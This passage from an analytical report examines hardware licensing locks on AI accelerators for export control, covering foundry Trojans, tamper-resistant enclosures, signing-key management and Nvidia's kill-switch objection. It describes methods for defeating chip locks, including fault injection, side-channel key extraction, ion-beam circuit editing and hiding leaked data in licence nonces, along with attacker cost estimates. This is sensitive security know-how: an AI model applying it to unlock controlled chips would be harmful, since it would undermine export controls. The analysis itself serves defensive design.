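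Products based on NVDLA may not be vulnerable, because another part of the chip may filter the commands first. But a missing permission check is the kind of flaw that could let an attacker get around a licence. The trial is encouraging because simulation confirmed what the AI found. AI models can also invent flaws or write rules that prove nothing useful, so the survey seems right to require simulation and formal proof.

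### How many finished chips to image

Even a perfect design doesn't show what the foundry made. Petrie therefore proposes taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits.

In *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany tested the method on real chips. They compared electron-microscope images with the design files for chips from four manufacturing processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files instead, and detected 37 of them. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of logic cells. They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells.

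An H100 is much harder to check because its manufacturing process is several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Its security blocks alone would contain about 90 million gates, and checking them would produce about 30,000 false alarms per chip at the same rate. The Bochum team also photographed only the lowest layers, so detecting a change to the wiring above them would require more images.

Imaging a chip destroys it, so inspectors can't check every chip. If the foundry inserted a Trojan by altering the main masks, every chip would contain it, and inspectors would need to image only one to find it. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask for a small share of a batch, so a few clean chips would be weak evidence that the rest are clean.

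Suppose the foundry has altered 1% of the chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is clean is 0.99, and the chance that n chips are all clean is 0.99^n. To be 95% confident of finding at least one altered chip, the inspectors need this to be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They have to image 299 chips, which would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware at $30,000 per chip. Spread over a production run of a million chips, that is about $9 per chip, plus the cost of the microscope work.

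A 1% share of a million chips is also Petrie's limit of 10,000. For other production runs, the inspectors would need a different sample:

| Chips made | Share that 10,000 altered chips represent | Chips to image for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, they would need 598 chips instead of 299.

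The microscope work is probably the main obstacle. The Bochum team combined 4,225 images to picture a 65-nanometre chip. The area they checked contained about 571,000 logic cells, or roughly 135 per image. At that rate, photographing all the security blocks on one accelerator would take about 670,000 images.

Inspectors could check only a few randomly chosen blocks on each chip, because a foundry that wanted to unlock a chip by altering its blocks would have to alter most of them. If it had altered at least half, ten randomly chosen blocks would include an altered one 99.9% of the time. Checking ten blocks would take about 670 images per chip, or 200,000 for the whole sample of chips. To find a new route that avoids the blocks, inspectors would also have to image the rest of the chip, though perhaps on fewer chips.

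The inspectors should choose which chips to examine themselves, after the foundry has finished making them. They also need to count wafers and masks at the foundry, because sampling can't find altered chips that the foundry never declared. Making ten thousand chips in secret would take only about 170 wafers if every chip worked, or a few hundred with normal losses. Unaltered chips from a secret run would still be locked, so an undeclared run is a serious threat mainly when the foundry also has altered masks.

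### The record of logic locking

Chip designers have worried for years about foundries that make extra chips and sell them. One response is hardware metering, in which every chip starts locked and the designer issues a separate unlocking code for each one. The designer can then control how many chips work.

*K-Gate Lock* (Lopez and Rezaei, 2025) describes a related method, logic locking, as a way to prevent piracy and overproduction. The designer adds gates to the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. For example, a gate might pass a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and invert it if the bit is 1. The foundry makes the circuit without knowing the key, which is loaded into the finished chip.

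Logic locking has a poor record against determined attackers. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) reports that new attacks have exposed weaknesses in many schemes. In the best-known type of attack, the attacker has the locked circuit plan and a working chip, and uses software to find an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's, and repeats the process until only working keys are left.

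Petrie's main block isn't vulnerable to this attack because it has no secret key to find. Its licences also expire, whereas a logic-locking key works permanently once someone has it.

Two other weaknesses are more relevant. First, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* notes that some locked circuits still do most of their normal work with the wrong key, however hard the right key is to find. Execution bypass is the same problem on an accelerator. Second, attackers can sometimes recognise the protective circuits and neutralise them without finding the key, and 10,000 copies of the same small layout would be easy to recognise.

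Petrie suggests making several different physical layouts from the same circuit description. An attacker would then have to work out a separate edit for each layout. The inspectors' work would hardly change, since they compare the images with the design files anyway.

A team has little reason to add logic locking to a licensed chip, because the issuer's key in the masks already locks stolen and surplus chips. Locking could even do harm in the blocks that handle secret keys. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) evaluated three locking schemes on five encryption circuits and found that the added gates can create new paths that leak the encryption key.

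## Protecting the chip against physical tampering

Even if the foundry makes every chip as designed, an owner can take one to a laboratory and try to remove the lock. Designers can make this slow and expensive, ensure it leaves traces, or have the hardware disable itself when it detects an attack. The right choice depends on whether anyone will inspect the chip afterwards and whether the owner cares if they find signs of tampering.

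### Resistance, evidence and response

O'Gara and colleagues define these kinds of protection, which roughly match the three levels of adversary:

| Protection | What it does | Adversary it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Makes an attack too expensive for some attackers | Minimally adversarial, with little to spend |
| Tamper-evident | Lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked the hardware | Covertly adversarial, with money but afraid of discovery |
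| Tamper-responsive | Detects the attack and acts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip | Openly adversarial, and indifferent to discovery |

They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat.

One product can combine several kinds of tamper protection. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small commercial device for storing cryptographic keys. Epoxy around its inner module resists tampering, and a security seal on the case shows whether someone has tampered with it.

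### Whether evidence is enough

Ansari argues that tamper evidence, meaning that attacks leave traces, is enough even against states. A state laboratory can edit or probe a chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses seals, cameras and visits to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than to make it physically impossible.

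Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a country had secretly opened 1% of its 100,000 licensed chips, inspectors who examined 299 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one opened chip, by the same arithmetic as for altered chips from a foundry. The country might report the opened chips as lost, so inspectors would also have to treat a large number of missing chips as a violation.

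Petrie and Aarne agree that evidence of tampering is enough to verify what an owner has already done, but not to guarantee what the owner will do next. A country that openly abandons an agreement doesn't mind what inspectors find. It could assign thousands of specialists to find a working method, then use it on one chip after another. Petrie and Aarne want to stop such an owner with an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can get past the lock.

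An offline licence limits future use, so evidence of tampering alone isn't enough if the owner might stop cooperating. Ansari's point about scale is a partial answer. It is convincing if the design forces an attacker to make thousands of edits to each chip, but much less so if one edit is enough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about putting any such mechanism on the AI chip itself. It expects irreparable flaws without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of insecure chips, and turns instead to separate verification hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one such method, which collects evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster. This could help inspectors at a declared data centre, but it can't disable a chip that its owner has moved elsewhere.

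### Attacks on the chip and its parts

An induced fault, such as the voltage disturbance described earlier, can make a signature check pass when it should fail. Dedicated defences don't always prevent this. The RP2350, a small microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, has hardware designed to counter such faults, but *Security through Transparency* presents five attacks that break its secure boot. The equipment is also getting cheaper. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that a researcher built from scratch a laser system for one of these attacks, and that such systems now cost less than €1,000.

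The effect of a fault is temporary. On a retrofitted GPU, one fault at start-up could let unlicensed firmware run until the next restart, perhaps months later. If a fault made a security block accept one bad licence, the block would gain at most a full counter, which would last the busiest switch in the earlier example less than two days. The attacker would therefore have to keep repeating the fault in thousands of blocks.

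Side-channel measurement means working out a secret from a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Ansari thinks well-funded groups could use commercial equipment to extract secrets from small cryptographic circuits this way. This threatens blocks that hold secret keys and the identity key that a GPU uses to sign reports about itself. A smuggler who copied the identity key could make a missing chip appear to still be in its rack.

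An attacker with better equipment can try to read stored secrets directly. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, shows that a widely used antifuse memory is not secure, although chipmakers have long described antifuses as a secure place to keep secrets. The researchers read the memory's contents with a focused ion beam, an instrument that aims charged atoms at a tiny area of a chip. According to IOActive (2025), the security company where they work, the simple form of the attack recovers only the combined values of two neighbouring rows of bits. IOActive thinks similar techniques would probably work on other antifuse-based devices.

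This attack threatens Petrie's blocks with stored secrets, but less than it threatens devices that share a secret. It involves stripping layers off the chip, and an attacker who extracts a shared secret can use it on other devices, so the damage doesn't matter. Each of Petrie's blocks has its own secrets, which are useful only on the chip they came from, so that chip has to work afterwards. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can read thousands of antifuse memories on a modern accelerator and leave it working.

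Attackers can also swap components. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If the licence record or the clock is in a separate part, a similar operation could replace it. Pairing the parts cryptographically prevents this, as it would for a separate guarantee processor. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newest hardware, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection between the chips in a rack, which provides part of the basis for such pairing.

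Pairing doesn't help if the trusted part is compromised. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) points out that most designs for chips made of several dies put security in one central chiplet. An untrusted manufacturer could compromise that chiplet, which also can't observe everything the other dies do.

The last kind of attack is circuit editing, in which someone cuts or adds wires inside a finished chip. A new design has defences against all five attacks, but a retrofit has far fewer:

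| Attack | Defence in new silicon | What a retrofit can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Induced faults | Detect voltage glitches and reset the allowance, and run checks at random times | Repeat the check in firmware and compare the results |
| Side-channel measurement | Store no secrets, or use circuits whose timing and power use don't depend on the key | Use public-key licences, which add no new secret to the chip |
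| Reading stored secrets | Give every block different secrets | Very little, because the GPU's identity key is already in its fuses |
| Circuit editing | Use many blocks with duplicate counters, placed among the logic they control | Nothing on the chip itself, so it needs an enclosure |
| Swapping components | Put the whole check on the main die, or pair the parts | Pair parts that already have keys, and seal the others together |

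### Whether the newest chips are too small to edit

Petrie argues that accelerators are hard to edit because they are made with advanced processes, for example below 7 nanometres. Their features are smaller than the resolution of most common editing tools, such as those that use a gallium beam. EAG (2020), a commercial laboratory, describes how such a beam can cut through a chip's wiring and deposit new conductors and insulators.

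The claim is reasonable for common tools, but a billion-dollar project could buy less common ones. Chipmakers use such tools to edit early samples of a new chip, so that they can test corrections before paying for new masks. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, who investigate neon beams for this work in *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, report that Intel has edited chips this way since 1989. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* advertises an editing system for chips with nanosheet transistors, which are well beyond Petrie's 7-nanometre threshold. Someone will probably sell such tools for as long as chipmakers correct their newest designs this way.

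The wires an attacker would target are also larger than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. On a 5-nanometre process, the closest wires are roughly 30 nanometres apart, and wires in the upper layers are many times wider. Designers should therefore keep the signals that control the lock in the lowest layers.

An attacker also needs a map of the circuit. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing a chip's layers to view the structures underneath with a microscope. This destroys the chip, but an attacker can sacrifice a few chips to map all the others made from the same masks.

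A change in chip design may help defenders for a while. Engineers often reach a chip's transistors by grinding down its back, which has traditionally been only silicon. Newer processes put the power wiring there. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel already has such a process in production, and Samsung and TSMC plan to follow. Thermo Fisher explains that thinning the back of these chips would destroy their power connections. Its new system for chipmakers is meant to avoid this by opening a small window instead, but an attacker could use it too.

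Small features make each edit to a chip more expensive but not impossible. Editing also takes rare skills, and ASM International's *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) calls it a "well-established highly specialized laboratory technique". Designers can't control how good the tools become, but they can decide how many edits an attacker must make to each chip.

### How a secure enclosure works

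A secure enclosure adds a barrier that an attacker must get through to reach the chip. It can surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack.

Many designs put a mesh of fine conducting lines in the wall of the enclosure. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall breaks or disturbs a line, which changes the measurement, and the circuit can respond within roughly a millisecond. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner unplugs the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could even supply power during shipping, much as refrigerated goods are kept cold in transit.

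The chip can also derive a secret key from the enclosure by measuring the mesh's electrical properties, as with the physical unclonable functions described earlier. Damage to the mesh changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the data it needs to start. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. A good design would therefore use the key at start-up and active sensors afterwards.

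Petrie and Aarne also see a problem with using such a key to protect the chip's firmware. If every chip of a model uses the same firmware, one employee who leaks an unencrypted copy could help attackers restart all of them. It would be better to encrypt something unique to each chip, such as the settings that tune its connections.

Radio sensing covers the whole space inside the enclosure. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a transmitter sends a signal and a receiver measures it after it has reflected off everything inside, which gives a fingerprint of the interior. Inserting a probe changes the reflections, and a large enough change sets off an alarm. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, the prototype's detection tests had used only metal probes.

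Once the sensors detect an attack, the usual response is to erase the chip's keys. This protects secrets, but Petrie's main security block doesn't have any. The designer therefore has to add a key that the chip needs in order to start, so that erasing it stops the chip.

Permanently disabling the chip is more certain. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses across a chip that works only if they are in the right state. An alarm would burn them and ruin the chip. The antifuses have to be part of the original design, whereas a circuit that applies a damaging voltage could be added to an existing board. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports mixed results from physically destroying GPUs. This method would also face considerable regulatory hurdles.

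If someone could remotely trigger the tamper response that disables a chip, they could use it as a weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message or software update can trigger it.

Good enclosures already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate what doing so would cost per device.

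### Heat and repairs

AI hardware is much harder to enclose than a device that stores keys. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, while one around both has to let air or liquid pass through. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

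Repairs are a problem because it is safest never to open the enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have

466 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 54 interruptions a day

Many failures need only a restart, but some need a technician to replace a part. An enclosure around a single chip would leave most other parts accessible for repair. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design and install, but it contains far more parts that can fail, and an attacker who gets inside can reach all the rack's chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed unit can tolerate a few failures. Spares suit Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, better than Google's grid layout,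 where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, its product is meant to prevent attackers from modifying AI chips or disabling governance mechanisms on them. This is the company's own description, not an independent test result.

### False alarms in a cluster of 100,000 chips

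A tamper response that disables chips will sometimes disable an honest owner's. Suppose each of 100,000 chips has its own enclosure, which gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. The cluster would then have

100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 false alarms a year

or about two a week. If each one ruined a $30,000 chip, the result would depend on the alarm rate as follows:

| Average time between false alarms, per enclosure | False alarms a year | Chips lost a year | Yearly cost |
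|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10,000 | 10% | $300 million |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 1% | $30 million |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 0.1% | $3 million |
| 10,000 years | 10 | 0.01% | $300,000 |

One false alarm per enclosure every 1,000 years seems tolerable for a cluster that already has about 20,000 interruptions a year. The manufacturer could test for this rate by running 3,000 enclosures for a year. If none gave a false alarm, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000 years.

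Reaching that rate would be difficult. A sensor that takes a reading every millisecond takes about 32 billion a year, so 100,000 sensors take about 3.2 × 10^15. Keeping to 100 false alarms a year would allow at most one for every 32 trillion readings. The designer could require two sensors to agree before the chip responds. If each gave a false reading once in 10 million and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 100 trillion, or about 32 times a year. However, an attacker could then prevent a response by fooling just one of them.

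The errors may also be correlated. A cooling failure could heat every enclosure in a hall and ruin thousands of chips in an afternoon. The table's averages don't show the risk of such large losses, and a buyer might reasonably refuse the chips unless the manufacturer or the issuer agreed to pay for them.

A milder first response would reduce the damage from false alarms. Halak, in *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning*, built a prototype with layered responses and a way to recover from them, which reduces false alarms. A licensed chip could start by setting its allowance to zero. An honest owner would then lose part of a licence instead of a chip, and the issuer could ask for an inspection before granting another. The chip would disable itself permanently only on stronger evidence, such as a cut in the mesh. This approach seems right for declared data centres.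 An openly hostile owner would ignore the request and carry on with the attack, so chips going to high-risk places need a lower threshold for permanent disabling. Their owners would have to accept more false alarms.

### Whether unlocking the chips is worth the cost

Petrie and Aarne don't ask for perfect security. They want circumvention to cost more than it is worth to most attackers. The earlier formula for the cost of an attack, F + N × c, needs two additions to test this. The attacker has to obtain the locked chips, and some attempts will ruin them. If a locked chip costs a, each attempt costs c, and a share s of the attempts succeed, then N working chips cost

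F + (N ÷ s) × (a + c)

Laboratory prices give a rough idea of c. IOActive cites a university that charges $200 an hour for an ion-beam machine and $165 for its operator, or $365 in total. The machines needed for the newest chips probably cost more. The other figures here are hypothetical:

- **One lock without an enclosure:** $50 million of research, 10 hours per attempt and 80% success.
- **One lock in a responsive enclosure:** $100 million of research, 40 hours per attempt and 50% success.
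- **10,000 security blocks without an enclosure:** $200 million of research, one minute per block (167 hours per attempt) and 50% success.

One minute per block is very generous to the attacker. So is the success rate, since half the chips would survive 10,000 edits only if 99.993% of the edits worked. For 10,000 unlocked chips, the total cost would be:

| Design | If locked chips cost $30,000 | If locked chips cost $3,000 |
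|---|---|---|
| One lock | $471 million, or $47,000 per chip | $133 million, or $13,000 per chip |
| One lock in an enclosure | $992 million, or $99,000 per chip | $452 million, or $45,000 per chip |
| 10,000 security blocks | $2.0 billion, or $202,000 per chip | $1.5 billion, or $148,000 per chip |

The second column assumes a lower chip price because a working lock makes stolen chips nearly worthless, so an attacker can buy them cheaply. Defeating the enclosed lock would take almost all of a billion-dollar budget at the higher price but less than half at the lower one. Only the security blocks would cost more than the budget to defeat at either price.

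The attacker compares these costs with the value of an unlocked chip. A chip that earned $2 an hour for four years would bring in about $70,000 before electricity and other costs. In that case, a commercial smuggler would find the single lock worth attacking at either price. The enclosed lock would be worth attacking only if stolen chips were cheap, and the security blocks would never be worth attacking.

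A state might value the chips far more than that, especially if it had no other way to get them. It would then be limited by machine time rather than money. With 100 editing machines running continuously, it could unlock 10,000 chips with enclosed locks in about 11 months, but the same number of chips with security blocks would take almost four years. O'Gara and colleagues put an accelerator's working life at around three years, so many of the chips with security blocks would be out of date before the state had unlocked them.

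## Issuing licences and answering the back-door objection

An attacker who can get genuine licences doesn't need to tamper with chips. A shell company can lie on its application, or a thief can steal the signing key and approve stolen chips. The chips would accept these licences because the signatures are valid. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for giving the public a say over AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. Even with perfect chips, the scheme's security therefore depends on how the issuer works and who controls it.

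### From application to licence

Petrie's 2024 paper outlines the process:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
2. The regulator decides whether the owner may use those chips.
3. If it approves, it signs the licences and passes them to the chip manufacturer.
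4. The manufacturer distributes the licences from servers it already runs. For a disconnected site, someone carries the files in.

Petrie would keep the manufacturer out of the decision because it has a conflict of interest. For example, it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. With the work divided this way, the manufacturer can't approve a chip by accident, and the regulator doesn't have to run a large delivery service.

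Officials can't examine every renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that renewals could be automatic under normal conditions. The issuer would refuse one if, for example, the chip had moved to a prohibited country or its owner had links to a banned organisation. Officials would then review owners rather than chips. Suppose 500 companies own a million licensed chips, and officials spend ten hours on each company every three months. They would spend 20,000 hours a year, which is the work of about a dozen full-time staff. Inspections would require many more staff. Staffing could be a problem in the United States, where the agency that enforces export controls is extremely short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

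The issuer can prevent owners from stockpiling numbered licences by checking each chip's signed report of which ones it has used. Suppose the issuer lets each chip hold 30 unused daily licences and has sent numbers 501 to 530. If the chip reports that it has used everything up to 508, it has 22 left, so the issuer sends eight more. To build a bigger stock, an owner would have to forge a report that overstates the chip's use, which requires the chip's private identity key. An old report wouldn't help, because it would show fewer used licences.

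A report of this kind doesn't show where the chip is, so the issuer still needs inspections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a government that claims some of its chips have gone missing while it secretly moves them to another data centre. The issuer can refuse to license those chips, which doesn't harm the government if they really are lost.

### How many signatures a million chips need

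In Petrie's 2025 design, every security block needs its own licence. If a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and renew twice a day, the issuer has to license

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 blocks a second

With 10,000 blocks per chip, the issuer has to license about 230,000 blocks a second. A few servers could probably sign that many licences separately with ECDSA, but the hash-based signatures that now look safer take much longer to compute. The smallest SLH-DSA signature needs roughly two million hashes, so a processor core that computes ten million hashes a second makes about five signatures a second. The issuer would need about 46,000 cores, all with access to its private key.

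Longer licences reduce the load, and batch signing reduces it much more. In the method described earlier, the issuer hashes all of a chip's licences together and signs only the final fingerprint. The table shows the signatures needed per second for a million chips:

| Renewal | Separate signatures, 1,000 blocks per chip | Separate signatures, 10,000 blocks per chip | One signature per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
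| Twice a day | 23,000 | 231,000 | 23 |
| Once a day | 12,000 | 116,000 | 12 |
| Once a week | 1,700 | 17,000 | 1.7 |

Five cores are enough to sign for each chip separately, even with two renewals a day. The issuer can also combine the fingerprints of 1,000 chips and sign the result. This adds only ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to each chip's file and reduces the total to about 2,000 signatures a day. Several organisations could then check and sign every batch, which would be hard to arrange at 230,000 signatures a second.

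The issuer also has to handle peaks in demand. If a power cut restarted a data centre with 100,000 chips, its owner would need a billion licences at once. If the issuer signed each licence separately and had just enough capacity for the average load, this would take 72 minutes even if it served nobody else. At $2 per chip per hour, the delay would cost the owner about $240,000. If the issuer instead signed licences in batches covering 1,000 chips each, it would need only a hundred signatures, which five cores could make in about four seconds.

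### What leaves a secure site

Each block sends out a 16-byte nonce per renewal, so a chip with 1,000 blocks sends 16 kilobytes and a chip with 10,000 sends 160 kilobytes, which a network can easily carry. The risk of a leak from an isolated data centre is harder to deal with, because a guard who inspects the outgoing file can't tell random numbers from encrypted data. A malicious circuit hidden in the blocks could encrypt pieces of a secret and send them out as nonces, and the licences would still work.

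A site with 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks, would send out 3.2 gigabytes a day if it renewed twice daily. That could be enough to leak an AI model with 70 billion one-byte parameters in 22 days. Weekly renewals would extend this to about ten months, which is still a concern.

The site could avoid sending the nonces. A computer that the owner trusts would hash each chip's nonces down to a 32-byte fingerprint and send out only this fingerprint and the chip's identity number. The issuer would sign the fingerprint, identity number and allowance together. Each block would check the signature and the identity number, then use 14 hashes supplied by the owner's computer to confirm that its own nonce went into the fingerprint. The signature would not work on another chip, because the blocks there have a different identity number.

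Each chip's outgoing data would fall from 160 kilobytes to about 40 bytes, and the signed reply would be about 8 kilobytes. A malicious circuit could still draw new nonces until the fingerprint began with chosen bits, but sending 40 bits this way would take about a trillion tries. Petrie's papers don't include this step, so engineers would have to test it as carefully as the rest of the protocol.

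### Stolen keys and lost keys

Anyone who steals the issuer's key can unlock every chip that trusts it, and if the key is lost, all those chips will eventually be disabled. Precautions against one danger can make the other more likely. For example, extra copies of the key protect against loss but create more opportunities for theft.

Petrie recommends hardware security modules for both problems. These tamper-resistant computers create a key and sign with it internally, so the key never leaves in readable form and is hard to copy. But an intruder who controls the computer that sends requests to the module can still get false licences signed. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, made its systems sign more than 500 false certificates. If an issuer served a million chips, licensing 10,000 stolen ones would add only 1% to its load, and it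 might not notice the increase. The module should therefore check every request against a protected list of approved chips.

Petrie also suggests requiring several organisations to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Suppose there are three signers. In any year, each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, and these events are independent:

| Signatures each licence needs | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance that nobody can sign licences | Signers who can block a licence |
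|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 3% | 0.0001% | All three together |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 0.03% | Any two |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% | Any one |

With a single key, the chances of theft and loss would each be 1%, so requiring two of three signatures makes both about 30 times less likely. With ECDSA, the signers can jointly produce one ordinary signature. Hash-based signatures are much harder to produce jointly, so each block would probably have to check two of them, one after the other.

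The issuer could limit the damage from a stolen key by delegating, rather than by putting a separate key into the masks for each batch of chips. Every chip would contain the same main public key. The issuer would use the matching private key to sign a certificate that allows a second key to license only chips 1 to 10,000, and a hundred such keys would cover a million chips. Each block would check the certificate and then the licence.

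A thief who stole one of these delegated keys could unlock at most 10,000 chips. The main key could stay offline in a vault, because the issuer would rarely need it. On the web, delegated keys expire, so a stolen one soon becomes useless, but Petrie's blocks have no calendar clock, so a stolen key would work for as long as the chips lasted.

Delegation also helps with loss. The issuer could use the main key to authorise a replacement for a lost delegated key, and the delegated keys would continue to work if the main key were lost. A saboteur might prefer to destroy the keys rather than steal them. If every key were lost, a million chips worth $30,000 each, or $30 billion in total, would be useless. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with strict control over who can enter them. The issuer could also split the backup of the main key among five custodians,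 so that any three could restore it but two could not steal it.

Temporary outages are much more likely. If owners renew weekly licences at the halfway point, no chip would stop for the first three and a half days after the issuer failed completely. With 12-hour licences, the first chips would stop after six hours and the last after 18. A storm that cut both the power and the network would be worse, because chips that use nonces lose their allowance when they switch off. Data centres therefore need backup power and a tested way to reach the issuer by satellite or courier.

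### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia objects in principle to giving anyone other than the owner this kind of control. Its August 2025 statement responded to calls for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely without their users' knowledge or consent. According to Reuters, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, had already called for rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

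Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It says good security uses several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch creates a single point whose failure could disable a system. Its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so it warns that the wrong person could do serious harm with such a switch. It also expects customers to lose trust in American technology. It rejects the comparison with remote locking on phones, because that feature is optional and controlled by the owner. It instead compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

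Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving government access. The government was to keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit check protected the data identifying the key. A user could forge that data by trying up to 65,536 combinations, and then use the encryption without giving the government access. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

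The comparison with Clipper is fair in one important way, since customers would again have to trust keys that a government held. But a thief could have used Clipper's keys to listen to private conversations, and could use a licence key only to make locked chips run. That would defeat the export control without harming lawful owners. Nvidia's objection is strongest if someone destroys the key or the issuer refuses to use it, because lawful owners would then be harmed.

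Nvidia has since offered more help against smuggling. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive accepts that no company can stop smuggling alone and promises to share information with the government. He also offers Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, but not a hardware lock.

### How far the replies go

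The security block that enforces a simple offline licence doesn't need to read the owner's data, and nobody can send it a command to stop. If the manufacturer tells buyers about the lock, it isn't a secret back door either. A guarantee processor is harder to defend on these grounds because it examines the owner's work.

An issuer that can refuse to renew a licence has a kill switch that takes effect when the current licence expires. It can also change the conditions for renewal after the sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues list new export controls as one reason to refuse renewal, so a company could lose the use of chips it bought lawfully if the rules changed. A licensed chip is more like a car that won't start once its registration expires than the car with a remote-controlled brake in Nvidia's analogy, but many buyers would still object to it.

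Governments could limit the harm by requiring licences for fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, which would exclude most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is a particular risk. A hospital might still depend on licensed chips rented through a cloud company, so essential services would need longer licences or backups that don't require one.

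Another worry is that the lock could contain a hidden command or a route for stealing data. If its design were published, outside experts could check for these, but Aarne and Petrie warn that some weaknesses are too subtle to find this way. They mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rival countries design the security parts together and justify every choice to one another. Even then, an issuer could misuse a lock that worked exactly as published.

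Shared control does address misuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This arrangement, the first row of the earlier table, has the highest risk of theft because the system's security depends on the most careless signer. Any member could also license chips that the others knew were stolen. The arrangement might suit a treaty among rivals who feared being cut off, but not American export controls, since the United States would hardly accept licences signed by China.

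If a licence needed two of three signatures, two states could combine against the third, and if it needed all three, any one state could demand concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case, in which a state secretly finds a way to unlock its own chips and then blocks approval for everyone else's. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of multi-party approval, and that it is still unclear who should choose the signers or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

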